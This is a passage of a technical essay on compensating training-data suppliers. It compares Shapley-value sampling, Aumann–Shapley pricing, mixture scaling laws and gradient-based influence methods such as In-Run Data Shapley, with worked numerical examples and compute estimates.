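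The axioms keep consistency and weaken additivity. Each part of the variable cost must carry some portion of the fixed cost, and a larger part must carry at least as much as a smaller one, but the axioms do not specify the portions. The only rule that satisfies these axioms spreads the fixed cost in proportion to the Aumann–Shapley prices of the variable cost. Dividing the fixed cost equally among units would break the rescaling axiom, and dividing it equally among goods would break consistency. If the same rule applies to a fixed cost subtracted from a model's value, every contributor loses the same percentage, and A gets 0.216.

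Many fixed costs also disappear if the cost function gives the lowest cost of making each quantity. In another of their examples, a firm can make two goods for 3 and 2 per unit, or pay 9 for equipment that lowers both costs to 1 per unit. It needs six units of each, so it buys the equipment and spends 21 in total. If it needed less than half as much of each, it would not buy the equipment. The cost function therefore has no fixed cost, and the Aumann–Shapley prices are 2 and 1.5.

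The same reasoning helps with small datasets. A developer with a hundredth of the data would not rent the same chips or train the same network, so that data should be valued at what the developer could earn from it with the best method for its size. This rules out some of the thresholds that Diehl and Wilson's analyst could choose, although someone still has to search for the best method at every size.

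An untrained model can also have a positive value. The fraud filter gets 80 verdicts right with no data, so the earlier table divided only the other 16. If the developer instead divides all 96 and assigns the untrained filter a value of zero, the bank's share rises from 44% to 49%. The 80 verdicts then count as a gain from whichever supplier joins first, and the two suppliers split them equally.

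### Fixing the measure in advance

The natural reply to Diehl and Wilson is that a contract or a regulator can settle these choices before anyone computes a share. Their own suggestions include agreed specifications, industry standards that limit the permitted choices, and records of how the analyst built the measure. Utility regulation offers a precedent. *Cost-Axiomatic Pricing*, from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, a reference work for regulators, describes principles that the affected parties can understand and accept as fair. Analysts use these principles to set upper and lower limits on how much of a shared cost each service bears.

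An agreement about a model would have to specify the test set, the score, how the score converts into money, how smaller models are trained and how the untrained model is treated. Additivity lets the parties agree on a measure for each product and apply the product's actual income when it arrives, so nobody has to predict which product will sell.

Such an agreement stops an analyst from choosing the measure after seeing the results, but suppliers can still bargain over the measure with some idea of what it will pay them. The bank in the fraud example may well know that its records lead to false alarms, and it would press for a weight below 0.8. A developer could respond by publishing the shares at both ends of the plausible range, which takes little extra work once it has trained the smaller models. If the suppliers' ranking changes within that range, it depends on the estimated cost of false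 alarms, which the parties can debate directly.

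## Computing shares by training smaller models

Once the parties have agreed on a measure, someone has to train the smaller models to be scored. The number of models depends on the cost-sharing rule.

### Counting the runs

With $n$ contributors, computing the exact owner-level Shapley value requires a model for every nonempty group, or $2^n - 1$ models. Three contributors need seven models, and 100 need about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Developers therefore estimate the shares from $m$ random orders of the contributors. For each order, they add the contributors one at a time and train a model at every step, then average each contributor's marginal contributions across the orders. This takes about $m \times n$ models, and the estimated shares still add up to the total.

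Computing Aumann–Shapley prices requires training a model at each of $K$ points on the diagonal path and measuring each source's marginal effect there. Measuring these effects directly requires another model at each point for each of the $n$ sources, trained with slightly more of that source's data, for a total of $K(n+1)$ models. Gradient methods, covered in the next section, estimate all the marginal effects at a point from the one model trained there, so they need only $K$ models. The serial rule requires the same number of models on its own path, except that it needs no marginal effect for a contributor whose data has already run out.

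Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the number of arithmetic operations in a training run at $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it processes. Training a model of the same size on half the data therefore takes half as many operations. For 100 sources of equal size, the table converts the counts into full-run equivalents, meaning multiples of the compute needed to train the final model once.

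| Method | Models | Full-run equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | 100 |
| Exact owner-level Shapley value | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $6 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Shapley value from 64 sampled orders | 6,337 | 3,169 |
| Aumann–Shapley, $K = 10$, one extra model per source | 1,010 | 505 |
| Aumann–Shapley, $K = 10$, marginal effects from gradients | 10 | 5, plus the gradients |

Shrinking the model in proportion to the data reduces training compute further, because compute then scales with the square of the amount of data. The last three entries become about 2,100, 336 and 3.3.

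The figure of 505 is optimistic. If the model's value grows with the square root of the text, 1 per cent more text from a source that holds 1 per cent of the total raises the value by 0.005 per cent, which would be too small to detect amid the randomness of training. The developer could instead remove the source entirely at each point and divide the drop in value by the amount of text removed. That change is a hundred times larger, and for a small source it gives nearly the same slope.

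The choice of rule can also reduce the number of sources that have to be measured separately. Aumann–Shapley pricing gives interchangeable data one price, so if the archives of 100 publishers fall into eight kinds, it needs marginal effects for only those eight, which takes 90 models and 45 full-run equivalents. The owner-level Shapley value has to treat the 100 publishers separately. If all the text is of one kind, Aumann–Shapley pricing needs only the final model, and the serial rule needs at most one model per contributor. In the running example, those are models trained on 3, 5 and 10 units.

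### Placing points on the path

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Aumann–Shapley prices to divide measures of social media activity among 1.67 million Bluesky users. When the prices have no closed formula, it averages marginal effects at the midpoints of $K$ equal intervals, 30 by default, and the error falls as $1/K^2$. Computing the shares for a million users took about 9 milliseconds, compared with about 15 minutes to estimate Shapley values from 1,000 samples. Neither computation required training a model, because the value being divided was given by a formula.

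Learning curves are less convenient because they are steepest at the start. In the running example, the slope is infinite at zero. Ten evenly spaced midpoints give shares that sum to 2.860 instead of the full model's value of 3.162, and 30 points still leave the sum 5.5 per cent short. The developer can notice the shortfall because it knows the full model's value, and can correct it by putting more points near the start. If the ten fractions are the squares of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with each slope weighted by the width of its interval, the answer is exact in this example, and the models take as much compute as 3.3 full runs instead of 5. But the smallest model is trained on only 0.25 per cent of the text, and the score of a model that small may mean little.

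### How many orders are enough

In the running example, A's marginal contribution ranges from 0.162 to 1.000 across the six orders. After 64 random orders, the standard error of A's estimated share of 0.471 is 0.047, or 10 per cent of the share. With 100 equal contributors of interchangeable text, the standard error after 64 orders is 13 per cent of each share, and reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 11,500 orders, or more than a million models. Most of this error comes from chance differences in how early each contributor joins. The developer can remove that part by choosing 100 orders in which every contributor occupies every position once. The estimate is then exact if the contributors are equal and their text is interchangeable.

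Truncation skips the runs that need the most computing. In Ghorbani and Zou's version, each order stops when the model's score comes within a set tolerance of the full model's, and everyone who has not yet joined gets zero for that order. With the same 100 contributors, a tolerance of 5 per cent ends each order at the 91st. That saves only 15 per cent of the computing and leaves 4.6 per cent of the value unallocated. Truncation saves more when the learning curve flattens early. It is unfair to a source that helps only large models, such as the specialist text in the earlier example, because it drops the steps that would give that source its share.

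Ghorbani and colleagues call such methods heuristics and offer formal guarantees for their own distributional estimator. They prove that if swapping one item for a similar one hardly changes a model's score, similar items have similar values. A developer can then compute values for some items and interpolate the rest.

*Group testing*, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses each trained model for every contributor at once.

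1. The developer draws a group size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/k + 1/(n-k)$, draws a random group of that size and trains one model on its data.
2. For each pair of contributors, it averages the scores over all the tests. A score counts as positive if the group contains only the first of the pair, as negative if it contains only the second, and as zero otherwise. Multiplied by a known constant, this average estimates the difference between their Shapley values.
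3. It looks for shares that match all these differences and add up to the full model's value.

*A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) simplifies the last two steps by adding an imaginary contributor with no data. The dummy axiom gives this contributor a share of zero, so the difference between a real contributor's share and the imaginary one's is the real contributor's share.

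To keep the overall error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, for scores between 0 and 1, sampling orders needs on the order of $(n^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(n/\delta)$ models, and group testing needs on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log n \log(n/\delta)$. For 100 contributors, group testing needs about 22 times fewer models, ignoring constants. Yet Wang and Jia report that several studies, including one of their own, found no clear advantage for group testing in practice. With 100 contributors, only about 19 per cent of the tests include one member of any given pair but not the other. Group testing also has to recover each small gain from averages of whole scores, whereas sampling orders measures it directly.

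### DU-Shapley

DU-Shapley rests on the result that, with many owners, the groups in the Shapley formula hold a nearly uniform fraction of the data. Garrido-Lucero and colleagues therefore replace random groups of owners with random samples of their pooled data:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[v(D^{(k)} \cup D_i) - v(D^{(k)})\right].$$

Here $D_i$ is owner $i$'s dataset, and $D^{(k)}$ is a random sample of everyone else's data, $k$ times the size of their average dataset. In the running example, the other two contributors of A hold 9 units, so the samples have 0, 4.5 and 9 units. A's estimate is

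$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sqrt{1} + (\sqrt{5.5} - \sqrt{4.5}) + (\sqrt{10} - \sqrt{9})\right] = 0.462,$$

against an exact value of 0.471. B gets 0.733 instead of 0.764, and C gets 1.922 instead of 1.928. The three estimates sum to 3.117, so the developer would have to rescale them to divide the full 3.162.

Computing one owner's share takes $n$ comparisons instead of $2^{n-1}$. Valuing all 100 sources takes 10,000 comparisons, each between two models, which requires about as much compute as 9,900 full training runs. That is three times the compute needed for 64 sampled orders, so the method is worth using only if it is accurate enough to justify the difference. In tests on six tabular datasets, each with 10 and with 20 owners, its mean squared error was 1.4 to 15 times smaller in all 12 cases than that of sampled marginal contributions with the same number of comparisons. The models were small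 and trained for only 20 steps or rounds.

For interchangeable data, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues bound the error by a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+\ln(n-1)) + \zeta}{(n-1)\,\mu^2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the other owners' dataset sizes, and $\zeta$ is large when some of those sizes are extreme. If the others all hold equal amounts, the bound is zero. The theorem also requires the learning curve to straighten out at least as fast as the inverse square of the dataset size. The square root is too curved for this, so the theorem does not cover the running example, even though the estimates there are close.

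The bound shrinks like $\ln n / n$ as the number of owners $n$ grows. If the total is fixed, the average share shrinks faster, like $1/n$. The theorem therefore shows that the error in money approaches zero, but not that it becomes a small percentage of each owner's payment.

### Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour model needs no training. It answers a question by looking up the most similar examples in its data, so a new example changes the answer only if it is among the most similar.

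Suppose the model copies the label of the example closest to the question, and the three examples, from nearest to farthest, have right, wrong and right labels. The model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or no data. The farthest example earns 1/3, since it changes the score only when it arrives first, which happens in a third of the orderings. Each nearer example earns the same as the next one out, plus an adjustment if only the nearer label is right, or minus it if only the farther label is right. The adjustment is 1/2 between the second and third examples and 1 between the first and second, so the second example gets $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$ and the first gets $-1/6 + 1 = 5/6$. The three values sum to 1, and the calculation doesn't require listing every group of examples. An algorithm from 2019 does this for any number of neighbours, and sorting the examples by distance takes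 most of its time.

Until recently, the method was impractical for regression models in which closer neighbours count for more, because the total weight in the average changes with every group. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, rounded the weights to a fixed set of levels and summed all the groups with the same total weight together. With five neighbours, the computation took 8.5 seconds per question for 100,000 training examples. When they gave random sampling the same computing time, its agreement with the exact ranking (1 means identical) fell from 0.93 for 150 examples to 0.34 for 100,000. They also prove that exact computation is intractable in general for some other measures of error.

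The examples are usually described by features from a trained network, so the method can rank them with little compute. But the values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model. A developer who uses them to pay contributors to a language model is using a different value function, and the shares may not match those computed for the language model itself. The method also treats each item as a player, so a contributor's total is a sum of item-level Shapley values.

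### When there are many sources

When the number of owners $I$ is large, the asymptotic formula of Tamine and colleagues could replace sampling. Its derivation takes three steps.

1. The value of a dataset is a smooth function of its average feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the mix of data. If a group holds $n_S$ items with average $\mu_S$, adding owner $i$'s $n_i$ items with average $\mu_i$ moves the group's average by $\frac{n_i}{n_S+n_i}(\mu_i - \mu_S)$.
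2. A large random group looks like the whole population, so its average is close to the population's, $\mu^*$. Adding the owner to $k$ others changes the value by about $n_i c_i/(k\bar n)$, where $\bar n$ is the average dataset size and the signal $c_i$ is the effect on value of moving from $\mu^*$ towards $\mu_i$.
3. Averaging over group sizes turns $1/k$ into the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(I-1)$ divided by $I$, which is roughly $\log I / I$.

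The proof assumes that the features are bounded, that the slope of the value function is bounded and changes gradually, and that the other owners are independent draws from one population with a maximum dataset size. Its most restrictive assumption, noted earlier, is that value depends on the mix of the data and not on its amount. This excludes any model that improves with more of the same data. The assumption fits better when a developer has more data than it can use and trains on a fixed number of tokens, varying only the mix.

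Suppose 50 owners hold good text and 50 hold the same amount of bad text, and a model's value is the fraction of its training data that is good. The signal is 0.5 for an owner of good text and −0.5 for an owner of bad text.

| | Good owner | Bad owner | Sum over 100 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic formula | 0.0259 | −0.0259 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.0311 | −0.0211 | 0.5 |

The formula gets the signs and rough sizes right, but its shares sum to zero, while the model is worth 0.5. This holds in general because the signals measure departures from the average, which cancel across owners. The value to be divided, 0.005 per owner here, falls within the formula's error term of order $1/I$. The formula can therefore show which owners are above or below average, but a developer with a fixed sum to share would have to add the average payment to each share.

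It also relates the Shapley value to the leave-one-out value, which takes much less compute. An owner's leave-one-out value is what it adds when it joins after everyone else, about $n_i c_i/(I \bar n)$. Under these assumptions, the Shapley value of an owner with a distinctive dataset is approximately its leave-one-out value times $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(I-1)$, or 5.2 for 100 owners. Training one model per owner would be enough if training noise did not hide the differences between models.

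As the shares shrink, sampling has to become more precise to keep the percentage error from growing. Tamine and colleagues show that this error is guaranteed to approach zero if the number of sampled orders grows much faster than $I^2/(\log I)^2$, where $I$ is the number of owners. This expression is about 470 for 100 owners and 21,000 for 1,000. In their simulation with up to 3,500 owners, sampling did better than this worst-case result because adding one dataset hardly changes a large group.

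### Extrapolating from small models

A developer can also shrink the model itself. Repeating the 64 orders with the compute of one full run would require models 56 times smaller, trained on 56 times fewer tokens. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, go much further and replace the language model with a simple text classifier. They sample 64 orders and store each group's score for reuse. To convert the results to the target scale, they multiply every source's gain by the same power of the ratio between the two scales. This leaves each source's percentage unchanged, so the method assumes that the sources' relative contributions are the same at both scales, and Xu and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees this.

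There is evidence that they change. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much single training examples improved models trained on datasets of different sizes. An example's average marginal contribution to a dataset of $k$ others closely followed

$$\frac{c}{k^{\alpha}},$$

where both $c$ and $\alpha$ depend on the example. For 1,000 film reviews, they averaged 1,000 samples at each of ten sizes from 100 to 1,000. Over three datasets and three types of small model, the fitted curves explained 93 to 99 per cent of the variation. Most exponents were between 1 and 1.5. Their faster procedure needs about 100 samples per example.

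Once the curve is known, an example's Shapley value is the average of $c/k^\alpha$ over all dataset sizes $k$. Suppose one example has $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, and another has $c = 10$ and $\alpha = 1.5$. The second is worth more in datasets of fewer than 100 examples and less in larger ones. At 10,000 examples, the first contributes ten times as much as the second. But averaged over all sizes up to 10,000, the second is worth 2.6 times as much as the first. If the average instead starts at 100, the smallest size Covert and colleagues measured, the first is worth 2.6 times as much as the second. Fitting a curve reduces the number of training runs needed, but the payment still depends on how far the developer trusts the curve at sizes smaller than those measured.

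### Shares from a mixture law

For whole sources, researchers have fitted formulas that predict a model's loss, its average prediction error, from the mix of its training data. An early form, in *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport* (2023), makes performance a straight line in the logarithm of the amount of data, with a slope and a starting level that depend on the mix. Shukor and colleagues use

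$$\mathcal{L} = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $h_i$ is the fraction of the tokens that comes from source $i$ and the other letters are fitted constants. They fitted it to language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error ranged from 0.31 per cent on one collection of web pages to 4.45 per cent on Wikipedia. About ten different mixtures were enough to fit the law for three or four sources, and about 20 for six or eight. All the small runs together used about four times the computing of the one 7-billion-parameter run, compared with the 3,169 full runs for 64 orders of 100 sources.

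Shukor and colleagues also fitted a version in which the effect of the mix changes with scale. For models that handle text and images, it predicts that documents mixing the two matter less as the number of tokens grows, and that larger models rely more on plain text. If this is right, shares measured on small models would underpay the suppliers of plain text.

The second term of the formula above depends only on the mix, and so causes trouble for Aumann–Shapley prices, as the fraction of good text did earlier. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a law that makes this easier to see. The loss on text from source $i$ is

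$$L_i = c_i x_i^{-b_i} + A_i (D h_i)^{-a_i} + E_i.$$

The first term reflects the model's limited capacity, which the sources must share. Here $x_i$ is the capacity that goes to source $i$, which depends on the model's size and the mix. The second term is noise that falls as the model sees more tokens from that source, where $q_i = D h_i$ is the number of those tokens. Dai and Zheng tested the law on 64 models of a billion parameters each, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. Their law had an average error of 1.53 per cent with 85 fitted constants, while a version of the law of Shukor and colleagues had an average error of 2.21 per cent with 595.

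To derive a share, take two sources with $q_1 = 4$ and $q_2 = 1$, and count both kinds of text equally. For simple numbers, let $a_i = 1/2$ and $b_i = A_i = c_i = 1$, and give the model a capacity of 10. The capacity then divides in proportion to the square roots of the token counts, and the average loss, apart from a constant, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{q_2}{q_1}}\right) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{q_1}}\right] + \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{q_1}{q_2}}\right) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{q_2}}\right].$$

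Let the value be the fall in this loss. At the full dataset, source 1's token count times its marginal effect is $0.125 - 0.0375$. The first number is the reduction in noise. The second is the harm from taking capacity away from source 2, whose text is scarce. At a fraction $t$ of the dataset, the first number grows to $0.125/\sqrt{t}$, while the second stays the same because the mix does. Source 1's Aumann–Shapley share, counted from a starting fraction $t_0$, is

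$$\int_{t_0}^{1}\left(\frac{0.125}{\sqrt{t}} - 0.0375\right)\frac{dt}{t} = 0.25\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{t_0}} - 1\right) - 0.0375\,\ln\frac{1}{t_0}.$$

Source 2's share is $0.5(1/\sqrt{t_0} - 1) + 0.0375\ln(1/t_0)$.

| Starting fraction $t_0$ | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 1's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.454 | 1.167 | 28.0 |
| 1/100 | 2.077 | 4.673 | 30.8 |
| 1/1,000 | 7.397 | 15.570 | 32.2 |

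Competition for capacity shifts value from source 1 to source 2 without changing the total, and every tenfold reduction in the starting size shifts another 0.086. The total grows without limit as $t_0$ falls, because the law gives a model with no data an infinite loss, while a real untrained model's loss is finite. The developer has to stop at the smallest size the law was fitted to and find another way to divide the value up to that size.

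The law gives an infinite loss whenever a source is missing, so it cannot be used to compute Shapley values. Dai and Zheng had to exclude mixtures with a missing source when they fitted the law. The diagonal path avoids this problem because it never leaves a source out.

A share depends on the slope of the fitted curve, which is harder to estimate than its height. With a square-root curve, withdrawing a source that holds 1 per cent of the text lowers the value by 0.5 per cent, which is a third of the law's average error in predicting loss. Errors at neighbouring mixtures may partly cancel, but neither study measured this. A law fitted to 17 broad sources is therefore better suited to pricing each kind of text than to distinguishing one publisher's archive from another's.

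## Estimating shares from gradients

Gradient methods score every item of training data, so they can be used to distinguish one publisher's archive from another's. A gradient lists how fast the model's loss on some text would change if each of its parameters rose slightly. Training computes gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so every training run already produces most of what is needed to compute the scores.

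### Changing the weight of one item

Influence functions came from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017 (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*). The method gives every training item a weight, normally 1, and calculates how the trained model would change if one weight were slightly different.

1. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the weighted sum of the items' losses. At the minimum, the items' gradients $g_i$, multiplied by their weights, cancel out.
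2. Raising item $i$'s weight by a small amount $\varepsilon$ upsets this balance by $\varepsilon g_i$.
3. The parameters restore the balance by moving by $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g_i$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, records how fast the total gradient changes as the parameters move.
4. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss on some test text, this move lowers the test loss by $\varepsilon\, G^\top H^{-1} g_i$.

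The influence score of item $i$ is therefore

$$I_i = G^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Removing the item means lowering its weight from 1 to 0. If the effect stays proportional as the weight falls to 0, the model loses $I_i$ of its value, so the score approximates the leave-one-out value. Both measure a marginal contribution at the full dataset, the end point of the Aumann–Shapley path. The developer needs only one trained model to score every item.

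A very small model shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose it learns a single number from four readings, 1, 3, 3 and 5, by minimising half the sum of the squared errors. It learns their average, 3. The test reading is 4, and the model's value is minus half its squared error on that reading.

| Reading | Influence score | Exact leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 | −0.444 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
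| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.889 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.444 |

The influence scores rank the readings correctly, but they sum to zero. This follows from step 1, because the gradients cancel at an exact minimum and so the scores cancel too, whatever the model is worth. Real training stops short of the minimum and usually adds a penalty on large parameters, so the sum is rarely exactly zero, but it need not equal the value to be divided. In this model the scores of single items shrink like $1/n$ as the number of readings $n$ grows, while the average gain from one more reading shrinks like $1/n^2$. The formula leaves out the smaller quantity, which hardly affects the ranking but makes up the entire total.

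This affects the plan to train models at $K$ points on the diagonal path and read the marginal effects from gradients. Halving every item's weight leaves the minimum where it was, so it doesn't reproduce the drop in quality from halving the number of items. The developer therefore has to train on smaller samples, use influence scores for the differences between sources, and use each model's measured value for the total.

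Gradient-based scores can also undervalue data that the model already predicts well. The two readings of 3 are half the data, but they score zero because the model predicts them perfectly. Similarly, a language model that has memorised a book has almost no gradient on it, so the book's influence score is close to zero.

### Integrated Influence

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, trace this weakness to the method's being local, since it looks only at tiny changes around the finished model. They integrate instead along a path that runs from a baseline dataset to the real one. The baseline has the same inputs as the real data but different labels (the answers the model learns to give). At the point $t$ on the path, the label of item $i$ is

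$$\rho_i(t) = t\,y_i + (1-t)\,\bar y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the real label and $\bar y_i$ the baseline label. The item's contribution to the change in test loss is

$$I(i) = -\int_0^1 G(t)^\top H(t)^{-1} J_i(t)\, \frac{d\rho_i}{dt}\, dt.$$

Here $J_i$ is the rate at which the item's gradient changes as its label changes, and $G$ and $H$ now come from the model trained on the labels at point $t$. The contributions add up exactly to the difference in test loss between the model trained on the real labels and the one trained on the baseline labels.

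Computing the integral would require a model for every point, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a sum over $K$ points. They start from the finished model and move the labels back one step at a time, updating the model with a single pass over the data after each step. With $K = 1$ and a suitable baseline, the sum is the ordinary influence function. For squared error, that baseline replaces each label with the model's prediction, so an item the model fits perfectly scores zero.

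The baseline has a large effect on the shares, as in the earlier example of four readings when every baseline label is changed from 0 to 2.

| Reading | Share of the fall in loss, baseline 0 | Share of the fall in loss, baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 1.125 |
| Sum | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The reading of 1 has a share of 8 per cent of the total in one column and a negative share in the other. The shares also depend on the number of steps. With the baseline at 0, they sum to 3 with one step and 7.05 with ten, instead of 7.5.

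Yang and colleagues adjust the finished model to do worse on the test question while keeping its loss on the training data low, then use the altered model's predictions as the baseline labels. They avoid a constant baseline because it would lie far from the real data and make the approximation worse. Since each test question has its own baseline, valuing two questions together can give different shares from valuing them separately.

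They tested the scores by training models on random subsets of the data and comparing each model's measured loss with the sum of the scores of the items in its subset. The rank correlation between the two is the *linear datamodeling score*. On a synthetic linear regression with little noise in the training data, Integrated Influence scored 0.859 and the influence function 0.856. When the training data was noisy and the test data clean, they scored 0.768 and 0.423 respectively. On 5,000 handwritten digits and a four-layer network, Integrated Influence scored 0.164, against 0.138 for the best of three rivals and 0.104 for the influence function. This test required training 5,000 models. Integrated Influence also found mislabelled images slightly better than the others did. All the scores on the digits were low, though, and the networks were tiny by current standards.

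Like Aumann–Shapley pricing, the method integrates a marginal effect along a straight path and produces shares that sum to a total change. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) compares paths for explaining a model's predictions. It recommends the straight line unless there is a better reason to choose another path, because the straight line tends to stay closer to data the model has seen.

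Unlike the Aumann–Shapley path, which changes quantities, this path changes labels. Every item is present in full at $t = 0$, with its input intact, so the shares measure what the labels added to a dataset of that size. They do not give a price per unit of text or measure what the developer would lose with less of it. A supplier of photographs labeled by somebody else would have no claim under this rule, although the labels are useless without the photographs.

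### The training run as the path

Jiachen Wang, Prateek Mittal, Dawn Song and Ruoxi Jia avoid both the baseline and the Hessian's inverse in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. Their method, *In-Run Data Shapley*, treats each update of the model as a small cooperative game among the items in that update's batch. A subset's value is how much the validation loss (the loss on text set aside for scoring) would have fallen if only that subset had contributed to the update. The Shapley value divides the whole batch's fall in loss among the items, and an item's total is the sum of its shares over all the updates.

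A single update changes the parameters so little that the fall in loss is almost a straight-line function of the update. Item $z$ then earns

$$\varphi_z \approx \sum_t \eta_t\, G_t^\top g_{t,z}$$

over the steps whose batch contained it, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the step), $G_t$ the gradient of the validation loss and $g_{t,z}$ the item's own gradient. An item earns money when its gradient points the same way as the validation text's. The shares sum approximately to the total fall in loss over the run. An earlier score, TracIn, has the same formula in its ideal form.

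Under this approximation an item adds the same amount to every subset of its batch. The leave-one-out value, Data Banzhaf, the Shapley value, Aumann–Shapley prices and the serial rule then all give it the same share, and splitting an archive among accounts changes nothing. A second-order version subtracts

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_{t,z}^\top H_t \sum_{j} g_{t,j},$$

where $j$ runs over the batch and $H_t$ is now the Hessian of the validation loss. This term lowers the scores of items that resemble others in the same batch. The item-level and owner-level Shapley values still agree, because each pair of items splits its interaction equally. Copying can still pay, though, since an archive submitted twice appears twice as often in the run and collects credit each time.

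The rules agree within a step because the method follows a single path, the actual training run. Suppose the ten units of text in the running example pass through training once, and the model is worth $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ units. If the developer shuffles the text, each unit's expected pay is 0.316, the Aumann–Shapley price. After a fraction $t$ of a long, well-shuffled run, the model has seen about a fraction $t$ of every source, which is the diagonal path. If C's text comes first, C earns 2.646, as it does under the asymmetric Shapley value. The payments therefore depend on the order of the training data, which the developer sets.

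The method is fast because it never computes any single item's gradient in full. In each layer of the network, that gradient is a product of the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The dot product of two items' gradients is therefore the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their error signals (for text, summed over pairs of tokens), and ordinary training already computes the inputs and error signals. The first-order version took hardly longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. A naive implementation took more than 30 times as long as either version.

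The four researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the Pile, a large public text collection, after removing its copyrighted parts. The run took about four days on one A100 chip. When they valued the training text by how much it helped the model with a passage of mathematics, papers from arXiv received a much larger share of the value than their share of the collection. The value of general web pages was positive at first, briefly became negative, and ended close to zero. About 16 per cent of the texts had negative second-order values. Retraining without them reached the same test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps.

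They also asked GPT-4 to rewrite training passages, used each rewritten version as the test, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 texts.

| Test text | In-Run Data Shapley (second order) | Influence function | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

They conclude that some owners deserve royalties even when the output does not resemble their text. The ranks support the claim that training text contributes to such output, but they do not measure how much it contributes, and a royalty would have to be based on that amount.

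*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes one drawback, which is that the developer needs the validation data before training starts. This is partly an advantage for payments, because the parties must agree in advance on how to measure the model's value. If the measure is revenue from products that do not exist yet, the developer can save copies of the model during training and approximate the scores later.

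### Which optimiser, and what happens afterwards

The GPT-2 run used AdamW, a version of the optimiser Adam, which rescales each parameter's update by the size of its past gradients. The scoring formula assumes plain gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't. Ding and colleagues derived a formula for Adam and compared both formulas with the measured effects of single Adam updates. The Adam formula's correlation with those effects was above 0.99. They give the SGD formula's correlation as 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 in different places, so it was less accurate, but it is unclear by how much. On GPT-2, their method kept 95 per cent of normal training speed and needed almost no extra memory.

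They also retrained small models to estimate Data Shapley values under each optimiser, found a correlation of only 0.06 between the two sets, and concluded that an item's value depends on the optimiser. The conclusion may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because noise alone could produce such a low correlation. The Shapley values that Wang and Jia compared agreed about as little between runs that differed only in their random choices.

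A more serious gap is that In-Run Data Shapley counts only an item's immediate effect. Other methods follow the effect to the end of training. If item $z$ took part in step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps of SGD, its final effect on the test loss is approximately

$$\eta_s\, G_T^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] g_{s,z},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss at step $t$. Each later step multiplies the effect by a factor that is usually smaller than 1, because later training corrects some of the same errors. If the factor is 0.9, only 12 per cent of the effect survives 20 steps. In-Run Data Shapley credits the item with all of it.

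Researchers test such estimates by replaying the run with the same batches and random choices, but leaving one item out of its update. This removes most of the training noise that makes ordinary leave-one-out values unstable. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the formula above and their own version for AdamW with these replays. The table gives rank correlations with the replayed results.

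| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Using the right optimiser reduced the error in every case, often by a factor of about two. The remaining error came almost entirely from treating each step as linear, and it grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the item. This is a problem for pricing pre-training data, because pre-training takes very many steps and the GPT-2 run on the Pile reached a learning rate of 0.0006, six times the highest GPT-2 rate in the table.

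### Models with 110 billion parameters

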